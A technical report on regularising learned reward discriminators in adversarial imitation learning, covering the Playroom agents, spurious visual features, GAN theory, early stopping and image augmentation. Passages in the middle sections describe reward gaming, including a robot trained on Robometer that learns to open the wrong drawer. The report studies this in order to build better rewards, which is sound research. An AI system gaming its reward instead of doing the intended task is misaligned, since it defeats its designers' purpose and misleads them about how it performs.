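# Regularising learned reward discriminators so that they respond to meaningful events, not incidental pixels

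## How a classifier becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to increase the total reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. In most other settings, somebody has to supply it, and one way is to train a classifier and use its output as the reward. A learned reward discriminator is a classifier trained to tell recordings of people doing a task from recordings of the agent. Engineers then train the agent to produce recordings that the discriminator classifies as human.

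Two sets of camera images can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the task. A classifier that separates them by the shade of a wall does as well on its training objective as one that separates them by what happened in the room. This report uses "regularisation" broadly to mean any change to training that steers the classifier towards the event and away from incidental details such as the wall's shade.

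### Tasks nobody can write a reward for

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020) trained agents at DeepMind to follow typed instructions in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms full of toys and furniture. One Playroom instruction is to put the white robot, a toy, on the bed.

A programmer could write a check for that one instruction, because the simulator keeps track of every object. The DeepMind group wrote one to score agents on a simplified put-it-on-the-bed task, though they never used it for training. But people in the Playroom typed 320,144 different instructions, and many of them have no precise meaning. In one episode a player asked for "the object next to the magenta table", apparently meaning a red aeroplane. The other player lifted a blue keyboard from beside the same table, and the episode counted as a success. Even on six kinds of task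 simple enough for a program to check, such as picking up a named object, human players scored below perfect, partly because their sense of when they had finished did not always match the program's criterion.

Outside a simulator, the difficulty comes earlier because no program has a list of where things are. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that roboticists had resorted to thermal cameras to track fluids and accelerometers to tell whether a door had opened. Learning from raw images was supposed to make such equipment unnecessary. Commercial video games pose the same problem, and *SIMA 2* (2025), on a DeepMind agent for 3D games, treats hand-designed rewards as unavailable there.

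A classifier can judge every state in a training run from a fixed amount of human work. People can usually tell whether a task has succeeded, so they could in principle give the rewards themselves, but they would have to make a great many judgements. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts before a judge sees a success, and a training run on a real robot passes through tens of thousands of states.

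### The Playroom recordings

In the Playroom, people played a two-player game. The setter received a prompt, such as asking the other player to lift something, then looked around the room and typed a suitable instruction. The solver carried it out. They had up to two minutes. Each episode used a freshly generated L-shaped room, so the objects varied and part of the room was often out of sight. Abramson and colleagues recorded 610,608 episodes, about two years of play, and trained on 549,468 of them. Their agents controlled the same robot body as the human players and received colour images of 96 by 72 pixels.

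Behavioural cloning uses such recordings directly, training the agent by supervised learning to copy the demonstrator's action in each observed situation. It needs no reward, but one wrong action can take the agent into situations that no demonstrator visited, where its errors compound.

To practise getting back on track an agent has to act for itself, and then it needs a reward.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

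Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took the reward from a contest. Their method, GAIL for short, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator learns by fooling a classifier. In GAIL the policy takes the generator's place. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what the agent observes.
2. Update the discriminator D on a mixed batch, with demonstrations as positives (target 1) and the agent's recordings as negatives (target 0).
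3. Score the agent's recordings with D and convert each score into a reward.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning so that it earns more of this reward, and start again.

Step 2 uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a two-way classifier:

L(D) = −E_expert[ln D(s)] − E_agent[ln(1 − D(s))]

Here s is an observation, D(s) is a number between 0 and 1, and the two E terms average over the human demonstrations and over the agent's behaviour. The loss is small when D is near 1 on observations from the demonstrations and near 0 on observations from the agent.

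To see what the best possible discriminator would output, take a single observation that turns up with probability p_expert in the demonstrations and p_agent in the agent's behaviour. Its share of the loss is −p_expert ln D − p_agent ln(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives p_expert / D = p_agent / (1 − D), and so

D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_agent)

Step 3 then pays the agent

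r = −ln(1 − D)

which, for the best possible D, equals ln(1 + p_expert / p_agent). Three values give a feel for it:

| D | How common the observation is, expert : agent | Reward r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 : 9 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 1 : 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 9 : 1 | 2.303 |

The reward is never negative, and it climbs faster as D approaches 1. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round and have the policy minimise a cost, ln D. Swapping D for 1 − D gives the version above, which is also the one that Abramson and colleagues use, as do Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*.)

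This formula rewards the agent for resembling people. Nothing in the loss refers to the bed or the toy. An observation earns a high reward if it is common in the human recordings and rare in the agent's, for whatever reason. The method relies on people mostly succeeding, so that an agent that comes to resemble them will succeed too. This holds in the Playroom, where raters judged 93% of the human instruction-following episodes successful.

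The reward also changes as the agent learns. Once the agent has picked up a human habit, that habit becomes common in its own recordings too, so p_agent rises and the reward for the habit drops. Ho and Ermon show that training the agent against the discriminator reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the human and agent distributions. When the two distributions coincide, D is 0.5 everywhere and every observation gets the same reward of 0.693. A flat reward is harmless at that point because the agent has nothing left to learn, but it does a lot of harm if it arrives sooner.

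GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on nine simulated control tasks, even with few demonstrations. The tasks ranged from balancing a pole to running with a humanoid body, and none involved camera images.

### What the Playroom discriminator receives

A single Playroom frame contains 20,736 numbers (96 × 72 pixels in three colour channels), and Abramson and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied GAIL to input this large. Their discriminator takes a sequence of frames spanning about one second and the setter's instruction, but not the agent's actions. The group trained its main agents with both behavioural cloning and GAIL. Cloning already teaches the actions, so the discriminator only has to compare the situations that people and agents end up in.

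This discriminator receives only one second of video from episodes that average 55 seconds, so it cannot check whether the solver has completed the whole task. It estimates whether that second, under the given instruction, is more typical of a human solver or of the agent.

Abramson and colleagues wanted that estimate to rest on "human-interpretable events", meaning things a person would mention when saying what happened, such as the toy robot landing on the bed. They show the reward over one episode in which an agent fetches the white robot as asked. The reward rises when the agent finds the toy and again when it sets the toy down on the bed. When they rescored the same video with the wrong colour in the instruction, the reward was lower. So in this case the discriminator was responding to the match between words and pictures, though a single episode can only illustrate the point. Oddly,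 the reward is also high at the start, while the agent is still waiting for its instruction. They attribute this to uncertainty, since a waiting human and a waiting agent look alike. By the formula, an undecided discriminator gives a reward of 0.693 per step, even when the agent is standing still.

### Other visual rewards

A GAIL discriminator is a co-trained reward, meaning that it keeps training on the policy's newest behaviour. Two other common designs fail in somewhat different ways.

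A success classifier learns from outcomes that people have labelled as successes or failures. The reward is typically the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) treats success detection as question answering, using human annotations to train a large pretrained model to answer from images whether the task succeeded. *RoboJev* (2026) presents an open detector for robots, also trained on success and failure labels, but does not test it as a reward for policy learning.

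Abramson and colleagues also built a success classifier, to grade agents rather than train them. They trained the classifier only on episodes between humans. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 82% on human episodes and 62% on those of their best agent, where guessing would give 50%. Human raters scored about 90% across both kinds of episode. This design is weak as a source of reward because the classifier has no labels for the kind of behaviour an agent produces in training.

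The boundary with co-trained rewards is blurry. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) needs only examples of the desired outcome as positives and, like GAIL, takes the negatives from the policy's own experience. Singh and colleagues add questions to a person. The robot occasionally shows the user the state that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, and the user confirms or corrects that rating. They used between 25 and 75 questions per training run.

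The third design is the frozen pretrained reward model. Its makers train it once on a large, varied dataset, and its users keep it fixed while their own policies learn. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained *Robometer* on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts. Given a video and an instruction, it estimates progress and the probability of success for each frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a similar family of models and warns that "even small reward mistakes" can affect how much a policy improves. *SIMA 2* uses Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, without specialised training. Gemini rates each video from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, and 50 or more counts as success. All three are attractive because a new task needs an instruction but no new demonstrations.

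### Uninformative rewards and exploitable ones

Żołna and colleagues divide the features a discriminator can use into task-relevant features, which indicate how well the task is going, and spurious features, which separate the training classes but carry no information about the task. In one of their tasks, a robot arm has to lift a red block while a blue and a green one lie nearby. The red block's height is task-relevant, but the positions of the other two blocks are spurious features that a discriminator can memorise from the demonstrations.

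A discriminator that leans on spurious features gives a reward that carries no information. If the agent's recordings always lose because of where the spare blocks lie, a clean lift and a fumbled one earn about the same, and reinforcement learning has nothing to work with. Żołna and colleagues tested the extreme case. They replaced the discriminator with an oracle that paid 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every agent frame, a perfect classifier that offers no advice whatever. On plain block lifting, agents trained this way ended up with roughly half the reward of agents trained with the group's regularised discriminator. With the spare blocks on the table they never got going. (They probably learned something on the plain task because the demonstrations also sat in the memory of past experience from which the agents trained.)

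The other harm is *reward gaming*, in which the agent raises the learned reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes this from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward, and groups both under reward hacking, though many authors now use "reward hacking" for gaming alone. In *CriticHack* (2026), for example, Luo, Xu and colleagues told a robot to open the middle drawer and used Robometer as the reward. Robometer scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer, and with training the robot opened the wrong drawer more often.

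Singh and colleagues explain why a policy can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. The policy searches for states with a high predicted probability of success, and some of those are false positives, often in places the classifier's training data never covered. Ruling them out in advance would require negative examples from the entire range of possible states. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. This rules out a guarantee for any imperfect reward across every possible policy, but it does not determine how much reward hacking a particular training run will produce.

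The harm a flaw causes depends largely on whether the agent can act on it. The agent can't control where the spare blocks lie when an episode begins, so a discriminator that relies on their positions stops providing a useful learning signal. But the agent can open a different drawer, so it can exploit a discriminator that rewards opening the wrong one. The harm also depends on whether the discriminator is updated during training. A co-trained discriminator receives each new exploit as negative examples, which tends to close the loophole, but the same updates push it towards whatever differences remain between the agent's behaviour and the positive examples once the agent behaves well. A frozen discriminator doesn't drift this way, but it continues to overrate any behaviour it overrated at the start of training.

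*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that a better reward model can in principle solve gaming, but lists whether this works in practice among the biggest open questions about the approach. Żołna and colleagues designed their regulariser to prevent uninformative rewards, and fixing that problem does not necessarily make a discriminator harder to game.

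## Why a discriminator that sees pixels learns incidental details

GAIL's training loss measures only how well the discriminator separates the human recordings from the agent's. When the recordings are images, a huge number of discriminators separate them perfectly, and most of these have little to do with the task. The discriminator that training produces depends on which differences are easiest to detect and on how good the agent already is.

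### Many boundaries fit the same recordings

*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of a human episode in which one patch of pixels is #ffb3b3, a pale pink. If no agent recording has that exact colour in the same spot, a discriminator can memorise the patch and recognise the episode as human, whatever the people in it were doing. One such detail per episode is enough to classify the training data perfectly.

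Images contain many coincidental differences that a discriminator can use to tell them apart. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, can reproduce any labelling of a set of images, provided there are no more images than inputs plus one and no image is an exact blend of the others. Żołna and colleagues gave their discriminator images 48 pixels square, which in colour is 6,912 numbers, and had 100 demonstrations for each task. A linear classifier can therefore perfectly separate the opening frames of those demonstrations from 100 opening frames from the agent. It could fit randomly shuffled labels just as well. A neural network is far more flexible, so perfect accuracy on the training recordings does not show that a discriminator has found anything to do with the task.

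The Playroom group had over half a million training episodes, which makes memorising harder, but they seem to have had the problem anyway. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports anecdotally that low discriminator scores on held-out human episodes were an early sign that an agent would behave poorly.

### What the theory of GANs proves

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gives conditions under which a perfect discriminator exists. They depend on the support of each distribution, which is roughly the set of images it can produce. If the supports of the real and generated distributions are bounded and don't touch, some smooth discriminator has accuracy 1, and its output is flat around every real and generated image. The same is true if the supports touch, provided both are thin surfaces within the space of all possible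 images and don't line up along any stretch. Two curves on a sheet of paper may cross, but a point drawn at random from either curve almost never lands on a crossing. Generated images form such a surface because the generator computes thousands of pixel values from a much shorter list of random numbers. There is good evidence that natural images do too.

Under these conditions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL reduces, is at its maximum of ln 2 no matter how close the two surfaces are, so a nearly correct imitation scores no better than a very poor one against the best possible discriminator.

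Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on an image generator. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy went to 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This was true even for the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images were remarkably good.

In GAIL, a perfect discriminator outputs 0 on every agent frame, and the reward −ln(1 − D) is then 0 everywhere. An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, which the theorem says is flat. A reinforcement learner uses only the output itself, but a constant output is no help either. The average policy update is the reward times the gradient of ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability of action a. If the reward is always c, this comes to

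c · Σ π(a) ∇ln π(a) = c · ∇ Σ π(a) = c · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the policy does.

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) make this argument and repeat the freezing experiment on a simulated humanoid learning to walk by adversarial imitation. The retrained discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 updates, and its scores for the humanoid's motions dropped to zero. It received descriptions of body motion, so a discriminator can reach perfect accuracy without seeing pixels.

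Adversarial imitation often works well, although the theory, taken at face value, predicts that it should hardly work. Diwan and colleagues call this an open question. They suggest that the discriminator may stay imperfect because its inputs keep changing as the policy learns. The experiments froze the policy and trained the discriminator to completion, which ordinary GAIL doesn't do. The theorems show that a perfect discriminator exists but don't establish which features it uses, so it could rely on any difference between the expert's data and the policy's.

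*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) addresses memorisation more directly, by comparing a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions with a finite sample drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is again ln 2, as long as the sample size grows only polynomially with the dimension. Even if an agent behaves exactly as people do, an unrestricted discriminator can therefore separate its recordings from human ones by memorising which are which, as in the case of the pink patch.

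Limiting the discriminator's size prevents it. Arora and colleagues prove that for a discriminator with p adjustable parameters, the separation measured on samples comes within ε of the true separation once the number of samples passes roughly

p · ln(p/ε) / ε²

leaving out constants. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion, that a small enough set of possible discriminators guarantees generalisation whatever the size of the generator. For a modest network of 100,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 140 million samples. A robotics group with 100 demonstrations is nowhere near that. But the bound states how much data is sufficient, and networks often generalise from far less, so it can't show that 100 demonstrations will lead to memorising. It just offers no protection at that scale.

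However, the same proof shows that a small discriminator can't distinguish the full range of human behaviour from a fixed set of about p/ε² examples (again leaving out the logarithm), so an agent with a narrow repertoire could pass as human.

A discriminator can also generalise perfectly while ignoring the task. In one variant of block lifting, Żołna and colleagues made the demonstrator's gripper a different shade from the agent's. A discriminator that relies on the shade also classifies every new recording correctly, so it has not failed by the standard of this theory. More demonstrations make coincidences like the pink patch less useful, but they don't remove a systematic difference like this one. Żołna and colleagues add that strong generic regularisation could make things worse, since the shade of a gripper may be easier to learn than the height of a block.

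### An improving agent makes the problem worse

Early in training, an agent acts so erratically that a discriminator can use almost anything to tell it from a person, including whether the block ever leaves the table. Żołna and colleagues point out that as the agent improves, the task-relevant differences shrink, and the discriminator has to rely more on differences that are irrelevant to the task.

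An invented example puts numbers on it. Say a task-relevant feature, such as the block being in the air, appears in 95% of expert frames. A spurious feature, such as a shadow in one corner, appears in 60% of expert frames and 40% of agent frames. The best discriminator for a single feature has log-odds of

ln(D / (1 − D)) = ln(p_expert / p_agent)

when the feature is present. The higher this number, the more strongly the feature counts towards "human".

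| Agent frames showing the task feature | Log-odds from the task feature | Log-odds from the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.25 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 63% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.41 |

At the start, the block being in the air is much stronger evidence than the shadow. The two are equally strong once the block is in the air in about 63% of the agent's frames, still well short of the expert's 95%. After that, the shadow is stronger.

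The exact crossover depends on the measure. The table counts only frames where the feature is present, so it omits frames with the block still on the table, which remain fairly good evidence of an agent. If we instead measure how accurately each feature alone would sort all the frames, the shadow stays at 60%. The task feature falls from 92.5% to 52.5% as the agent goes from lifting the block 10% of the time to 90%, and it drops below the shadow once the agent passes 75%. The task feature becomes less useful by either measure, and its effect on the reward shrinks too. With a discriminator that uses only the task feature, the reward for a frame with the block in the air is 2.30 higher than for one without when the agent lifts the block 10% of the time, and 0.32 higher when it does so 90% of the time.

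The Playroom discriminator's loss rose at first, as the agent became harder to tell from a person, and later fell as the discriminator got better at separating the two. Either spurious features or real remaining flaws in the agent's behaviour would produce this curve, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell which the discriminator was using.

Some evidence points the other way. When Diwan and colleagues froze their humanoid's policy and kept training the discriminator, the rewards for the unchanged behaviour varied widely, though less for policies that had trained longer. Adversarial training may well become more stable as the agent improves if the inputs describe only the agent's own body. The same may not hold for a discriminator that sees pixels, because a camera also records the room.

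### Stopping successful episodes early

If success in the agent's recordings drives the discriminator to spurious features, one remedy is to keep success out of those recordings. Żołna and colleagues do this with *actor early stopping*, which ends each training episode soon after the agent starts to do well and begins a new one. Successful frames then remain common in the demonstrations and rare in the agent's data, so the discriminator can keep using them to identify the expert. In the example above, holding the agent's rate at 30% would keep the task feature's log-odds at 1.15, nearly three times those of the shadow.

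Imitation learning has no true reward to show when an episode is going well, so the researchers used the discriminator's own score. They restarted an episode once the score had been above that episode's median so far for ten steps in a row. They compared this rule with two others on three tasks for a simulated arm: lifting a red cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on a blue one.

- Stopping on the true task reward worked best. A real application wouldn't have that reward, so this serves as an upper bound.
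- The adaptive rule reached human performance on all three tasks.
- Stopping after a fixed number of steps could work very well with tuning, but results were very sensitive to the number, and no single setting suited every task.

Stopping episodes using the true reward worked best, which is good support for the explanation because the true reward is the most reliable way to cut off success and nothing else. The adaptive rule is more fragile in principle because it depends on the discriminator it is meant to protect. If the discriminator's score tracked a shadow, the rule would stop episodes at the wrong moments.

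GAIL with early stopping made no progress on insertion, a harder task. Early stopping also can't help when a spurious feature is visible in the first frame, because the discriminator can already use it to distinguish the agent from the expert.

### Features the agent cannot change

An image generator controls every pixel that its discriminator receives. If the discriminator picks up on a background colour, the generator can change the colour to remove the difference. A robot can't control everything its discriminator sees. Żołna and colleagues give initial conditions and overall brightness as examples, and they suspect that spurious features therefore do more damage in robotics than in image generation.

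The reward depends on the ratio of p_expert to p_agent, and when two features are independent, their ratios multiply. In the block example, at the stage where the agent has the block in the air 10% of the time, a discriminator that judges only the block gives a frame a reward of 2.35 with the block in the air and 0.05 without. If the discriminator has also learned that the arrangement of objects on the table is 1,000 times rarer in the demonstrations than in the agent's recordings, both ratios shrink by a factor of 1,000, and the rewards fall to 0.0095 and 0.00006. Lifting the block still earns a higher reward, but the gap has shrunk from 2.30 to less than 0.01, and small errors in the network's output can easily exceed it. Training also does little to make the discriminator keep tracking the block, because its loss on these frames is already close to zero.

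Using ln D as the reward instead would keep the gap large in theory. In practice it replaces one problem with another, because ln D goes to minus infinity as D approaches 0. Arjovsky and Bottou analysed the corresponding change for image generators and found that the updates became extremely noisy as the discriminator improved.

If the agent has some control over the feature, its policy can instead drift towards situations that match the demonstrations in their spurious features but contain no meaningful behaviour. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) describes this failure by adapting a standard example from image recognition, in which a classifier tells cows from camels by the landscape behind them. If the classifier's output guides a camera operator, and the landscape is easier to judge than the animal, the camera may end up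 framing scenery with no animal in it.

*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a milder case in a simulated version of the table-top game Klask, where a player steers a peg to hit a ball. Its GAIL training looked healthy, with a stable loss and a near-chance discriminator accuracy of 55–60%, which in theory means the agent has almost caught up with the expert. Yet the agent played poorly. Probing the discriminator showed that its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Good players typically stay near the ball, and the expert's own training reward had included a term for doing so, but staying close isn't the same as playing well. The discriminator may also have been telling the agent from the expert by the size of their actions. It received single frames of game data, without camera images, so here too the problem arose without pixels.

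### Two spare blocks

The block-lifting experiments of Żołna and colleagues show most clearly what goes wrong with a visual discriminator. The agent scores 1 for each step on which it has the red block lifted, up to 200 per episode, but this score is used only for evaluation. GAIL with early stopping scored about 165, but only about 30 when two spare blocks were also on the table.

The extra blocks hurt GAIL through its discriminator, which reached perfect accuracy by memorising the 100 initial block layouts in the demonstrations. The scene itself was still readable, since behavioural cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them. So did GAIL, scoring about 180, once the researchers added constraining sets, which are pairs of observations that differ only in spurious features. The discriminator needs the position of the red block to reward a lift, so blurring the image until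 positions disappear would not solve the problem.

To confirm this, the group started each of the agent's training episodes from one of the demonstration layouts, so the discriminator could no longer use layouts to tell the agent's episodes from the demonstrations. GAIL with early stopping then learned much better, even though the evaluation still used ordinary random layouts. The blocks, images and demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement is hard to explain by anything except the layouts.

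They also collected 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. As training went on, the discriminator's scores approached 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but fell below 0.5 for the extra ones, so it was classifying people who lifted the block as the agent. An agent that lifted the block perfectly from a new layout would probably score no better. The Playroom group used this check informally, and it needs only a few spare demonstrations. It detects memorised coincidences but would miss a systematic difference between demonstrators and the agent. If every demonstrator's gripper is dark, the spare demonstrations show a dark gripper too and score well.

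The group's oracle, which separates expert from agent perfectly, is the extreme case of this process. With the spare blocks on the table, agents trained with it averaged less than 5 out of 200. GAIL scored roughly 30 in the same setting, which suggests that its reward still carried a little information about lifting.

These results come from one simulator with 100 demonstrations per task, so they don't establish how often discriminators memorise layouts with thousands of demonstrations.

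### What other learned visual rewards respond to

Other visual rewards share this weakness. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the true reward of simple games directly from images. The task was, if anything, easy, because there was no adversary and no noisy human labels. The researchers then measured which parts of the image influenced the prediction and tested their guesses with hand-made images.

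In one game, the agent moves around a small grid and earns a reward of 1 for stepping onto a goal block, which covers the block. The network learned the shortcut of predicting 0 whenever a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. It predicted about 1 for an image with no goal at all, and about 0 for an image with two goals where the agent was standing on one of them. The feature a network learns can also depend on incidental details such as when the display updates. In Seaquest, an Atari game, the network mostly used the score display, but in Breakout it used the ball, apparently because the displayed score there updates one step too late to be useful.

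However, a reward that depends on a strange feature doesn't always ruin the policy. On a grid with two goals, agents trained on the shortcut reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one. In Seaquest with the display visible, agents trained on the learned reward scored 712, which was 41% of the 1,746 scored by agents trained on the true reward. Hiding the display made the learned reward much noisier, but agents trained on it then scored 540 against 934, or 58%. Michaud and colleagues conclude that inspecting a reward network shows which features its output depends on, but not whether a policy trained on it will fail. Their grid reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that removed all the goals.

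Large pretrained reward models are trained on far more varied data than any of these networks, but they still respond to the wrong things. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *AnyviewMeter* that robot reward models can change their predictions when the camera moves or something blocks the view, even when the state of the task is the same. Giving the reward model Robometer explicit camera geometry cut its error under a changed field of view by about 21%, compared with fine-tuning on the images alone. Luo and colleagues found that Robometer ranked a successful drawer opening above a failed one 85% of the time, but above opening the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

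Sometimes the training data isn't enough to determine which feature matters. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a reward was supposed to depend on how close a robot arm came to a laptop. Every model that learned from corrections to the robot's movements tied the reward to the place where the laptop and a cup had started out. The laptop had never moved, so the object and its location explained the corrections equally well. Once the training data included examples with the laptop moved, one of the models learned something close to the intended reward. Drawing on research on causality, Żołna and colleagues likewise doubt that generic regularisation or altered images can solve the problem in general, because choosing between two explanations that fit the data equally well requires an added assumption or new data.

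## Altering the input images during training

Input augmentation is a standard defence against memorised details. Each time a training image is used, the program randomly shifts, tilts, darkens or otherwise alters it, and the discriminator trains on the altered copy. Designers choose alterations that preserve the image's meaning. If the alterations scramble a detail, such as the exact position of a pink patch, the discriminator can no longer rely on that detail to identify a human recording.

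### What a random alteration hides

With t standing for the random alteration, the discriminator's loss becomes

L(D) = −E_expert,t[ln D(t(s))] − E_agent,t[ln(1 − D(t(s)))]

The best possible discriminator follows the same formula as before, but p_expert and p_agent are now the probabilities of the altered image, so anything the alteration erased can no longer affect them.

Random alterations must be large compared with the difference they are meant to hide. In an invented example, every human frame has an average brightness of 0.50 and every agent frame 0.52, so brightness alone identifies the agent perfectly. Shifting each frame's brightness by a random amount of up to 0.20 either way spreads human frames evenly over 0.30 to 0.70 and agent frames over 0.32 to 0.72. The two ranges overlap by 95%, and inside the overlap both kinds of frame are equally common, so brightness has no effect on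 the reward there. The best accuracy from brightness alone falls from 100% to 52.5%. If the original gap were 0.30 instead of 0.02, the same shifts would still leave an accuracy of 87.5%.

This loss does not require the discriminator to give the same output for two versions of one frame. A large enough network could still memorise every version, but it would have many more images to memorise.

### Both classes need the same alterations

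If engineers tilted only the human demonstrations, the discriminator could identify them by their tilted horizons. *Image Augmentations for GAN Training* (2020) makes this argument for image generators, and reports that altering both real and generated images substantially improves the results.

To measure what happens otherwise, Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020). They scored it by FID, which measures how far the generated images are from real ones (lower is better).

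| Where the alterations apply | FID, shifts only | FID, shifts, masked squares and colour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9.59 | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 19.16 | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, but only while the discriminator trains | 100.13 | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, while either network trains | 9.04 | 8.59 |

When only the real images were altered, the generator copied the alterations, so its images had blank squares and unnatural colours. Altering both real and generated images, but only when training the discriminator, gave even worse results. The discriminator classified over 90% of altered images correctly but identified fewer than 10% of the generator's unaltered images as generated, so the generator could fool it without producing better images.

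The same mismatch can arise in GAIL if engineers alter the frames for training the discriminator but not for computing rewards. The discriminator then has to score images unlike the ones it trained on. (For an image generator the alteration also has to be differentiable, so that slopes can pass back through it. GAIL has no such restriction.)

Newer image generators follow the same rule when adding noise. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes SDXL-Lightning, which trains a fast generator to match a slower one. For one-step generation, it adds noise to both generators' outputs before the discriminator compares them.

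### Alterations that leak

A generator can learn to produce altered images even when both classes are altered in the same way. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) call this leaking in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, and show that it can't happen if the alteration is invertible as an operation on whole distributions, even if nobody could undo it on a single image. Blanking out 90% of all images meets this condition, because the remaining 10% still show what the originals looked like. Rotating every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability does not, because upright and upside-down originals then give the same mixture.

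Skipping the rotation some of the time fixes this. Say a share q of the generator's images are upright, and the program applies the random rotation with probability p. The share of upright images after alteration is

(1 − p) · q + p / 4

so any difference in q between real and generated images survives, multiplied by 1 − p. At p = 0.5 half of it is left, at p = 0.8 a fifth, and at p = 1 nothing. In the experiments of Karras and colleagues, generated images always faced the right way as long as p stayed below about 0.85. They suggest 0.8 as a practical limit.

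An older method, balanced consistency regularisation, directly trains the discriminator to be invariant by penalising it whenever its output differs between two versions of an image. Karras and colleagues point out that a discriminator that has become invariant to shifts does not penalise shifted images, and the generator they trained this way produced jittered faces.

A GAIL agent can act in ways that have the same effect as some alterations, although it can't draw blank squares into its camera images. For example, turning its head slightly moves the picture much as a shift does. A discriminator that ignores small shifts gives the same reward whether or not the agent looks straight at the toy, which probably does little harm. Mirroring the images at random would be worse, because the discriminator could no longer tell whether the agent had put a toy to the left or right of the bed. *rQdia*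 (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent is rewarded for moving right and rotating the image may change the correct reward. In general, the reward can't discourage a mistake that the alterations hide completely.

### How much alteration to use

Karras and colleagues adjusted p during training. They started it at zero and checked every four batches what share of the training images the discriminator rated as real. They increased p if the share was above 80%, which they took as a sign of memorisation, and reduced it if the share was below 80%. This worked better than the best fixed value they could find.

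The rule would need care in imitation learning. Early on, a discriminator can recognise nearly every demonstration simply because the agent is still hopeless, and this isn't memorisation. Their other measure avoids the confusion by using held-out real images:

r = (mean score on training images − mean score on held-out images) / (mean score on training images − mean score on generated images)

The measure is 0 when held-out images score like training images and 1 when they score like generated ones. Applied to held-out demonstrations instead, it would quantify the check that Żołna and colleagues made with their spare demonstrations, but like that check, it would miss systematic differences.

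The benefit also depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 training images, Karras and colleagues got most of the improvement from moving, flipping, rotating and scaling the image. Colour changes helped a little, while noise and masked squares barely helped. With 140,000 images, every kind of alteration made the results worse. Robotics groups with 100 demonstrations clearly have small datasets. It is harder to say whether the Playroom's dataset of over half a million episodes counts as large, because frames from the same episode closely resemble each other.

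*A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) describes two later variations on this idea. One randomly labels some generated images as real to keep the discriminator from becoming overconfident, and the other adds noise according to how much the discriminator overfits. However, *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues' alterations gave poor results when adversarial training started from a pretrained image generator, possibly because the pretraining had already used augmentation. The paper's final method omits them and instead penalises steep changes in the discriminator's output.

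### Two recipes for reward discriminators

The Playroom discriminator used RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen operations to each image and is popular for training image classifiers. RandAugment usually changes colours as well as geometry, but *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* lists only geometric operations. Żołna and colleagues used a broader mix of operations for their robot arms.

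| | Playroom | Block lifting and other arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Two random operations from rotation, shearing and translation, plus a random crop by 10 pixels | Random cropping and rotation |
| Colour and light | None | Random brightness, contrast and saturation |
| Other | None | Gaussian noise; with several cameras, randomly dropping some but always keeping at least one |

Ten pixels are about a tenth of the width of a Playroom frame and a seventh of its height. If the crop can start at any of 11 positions in each direction, a single frame has 121 versions before any rotation or shearing, so a discriminator can no longer identify an episode by checking the colour of one fixed pixel.

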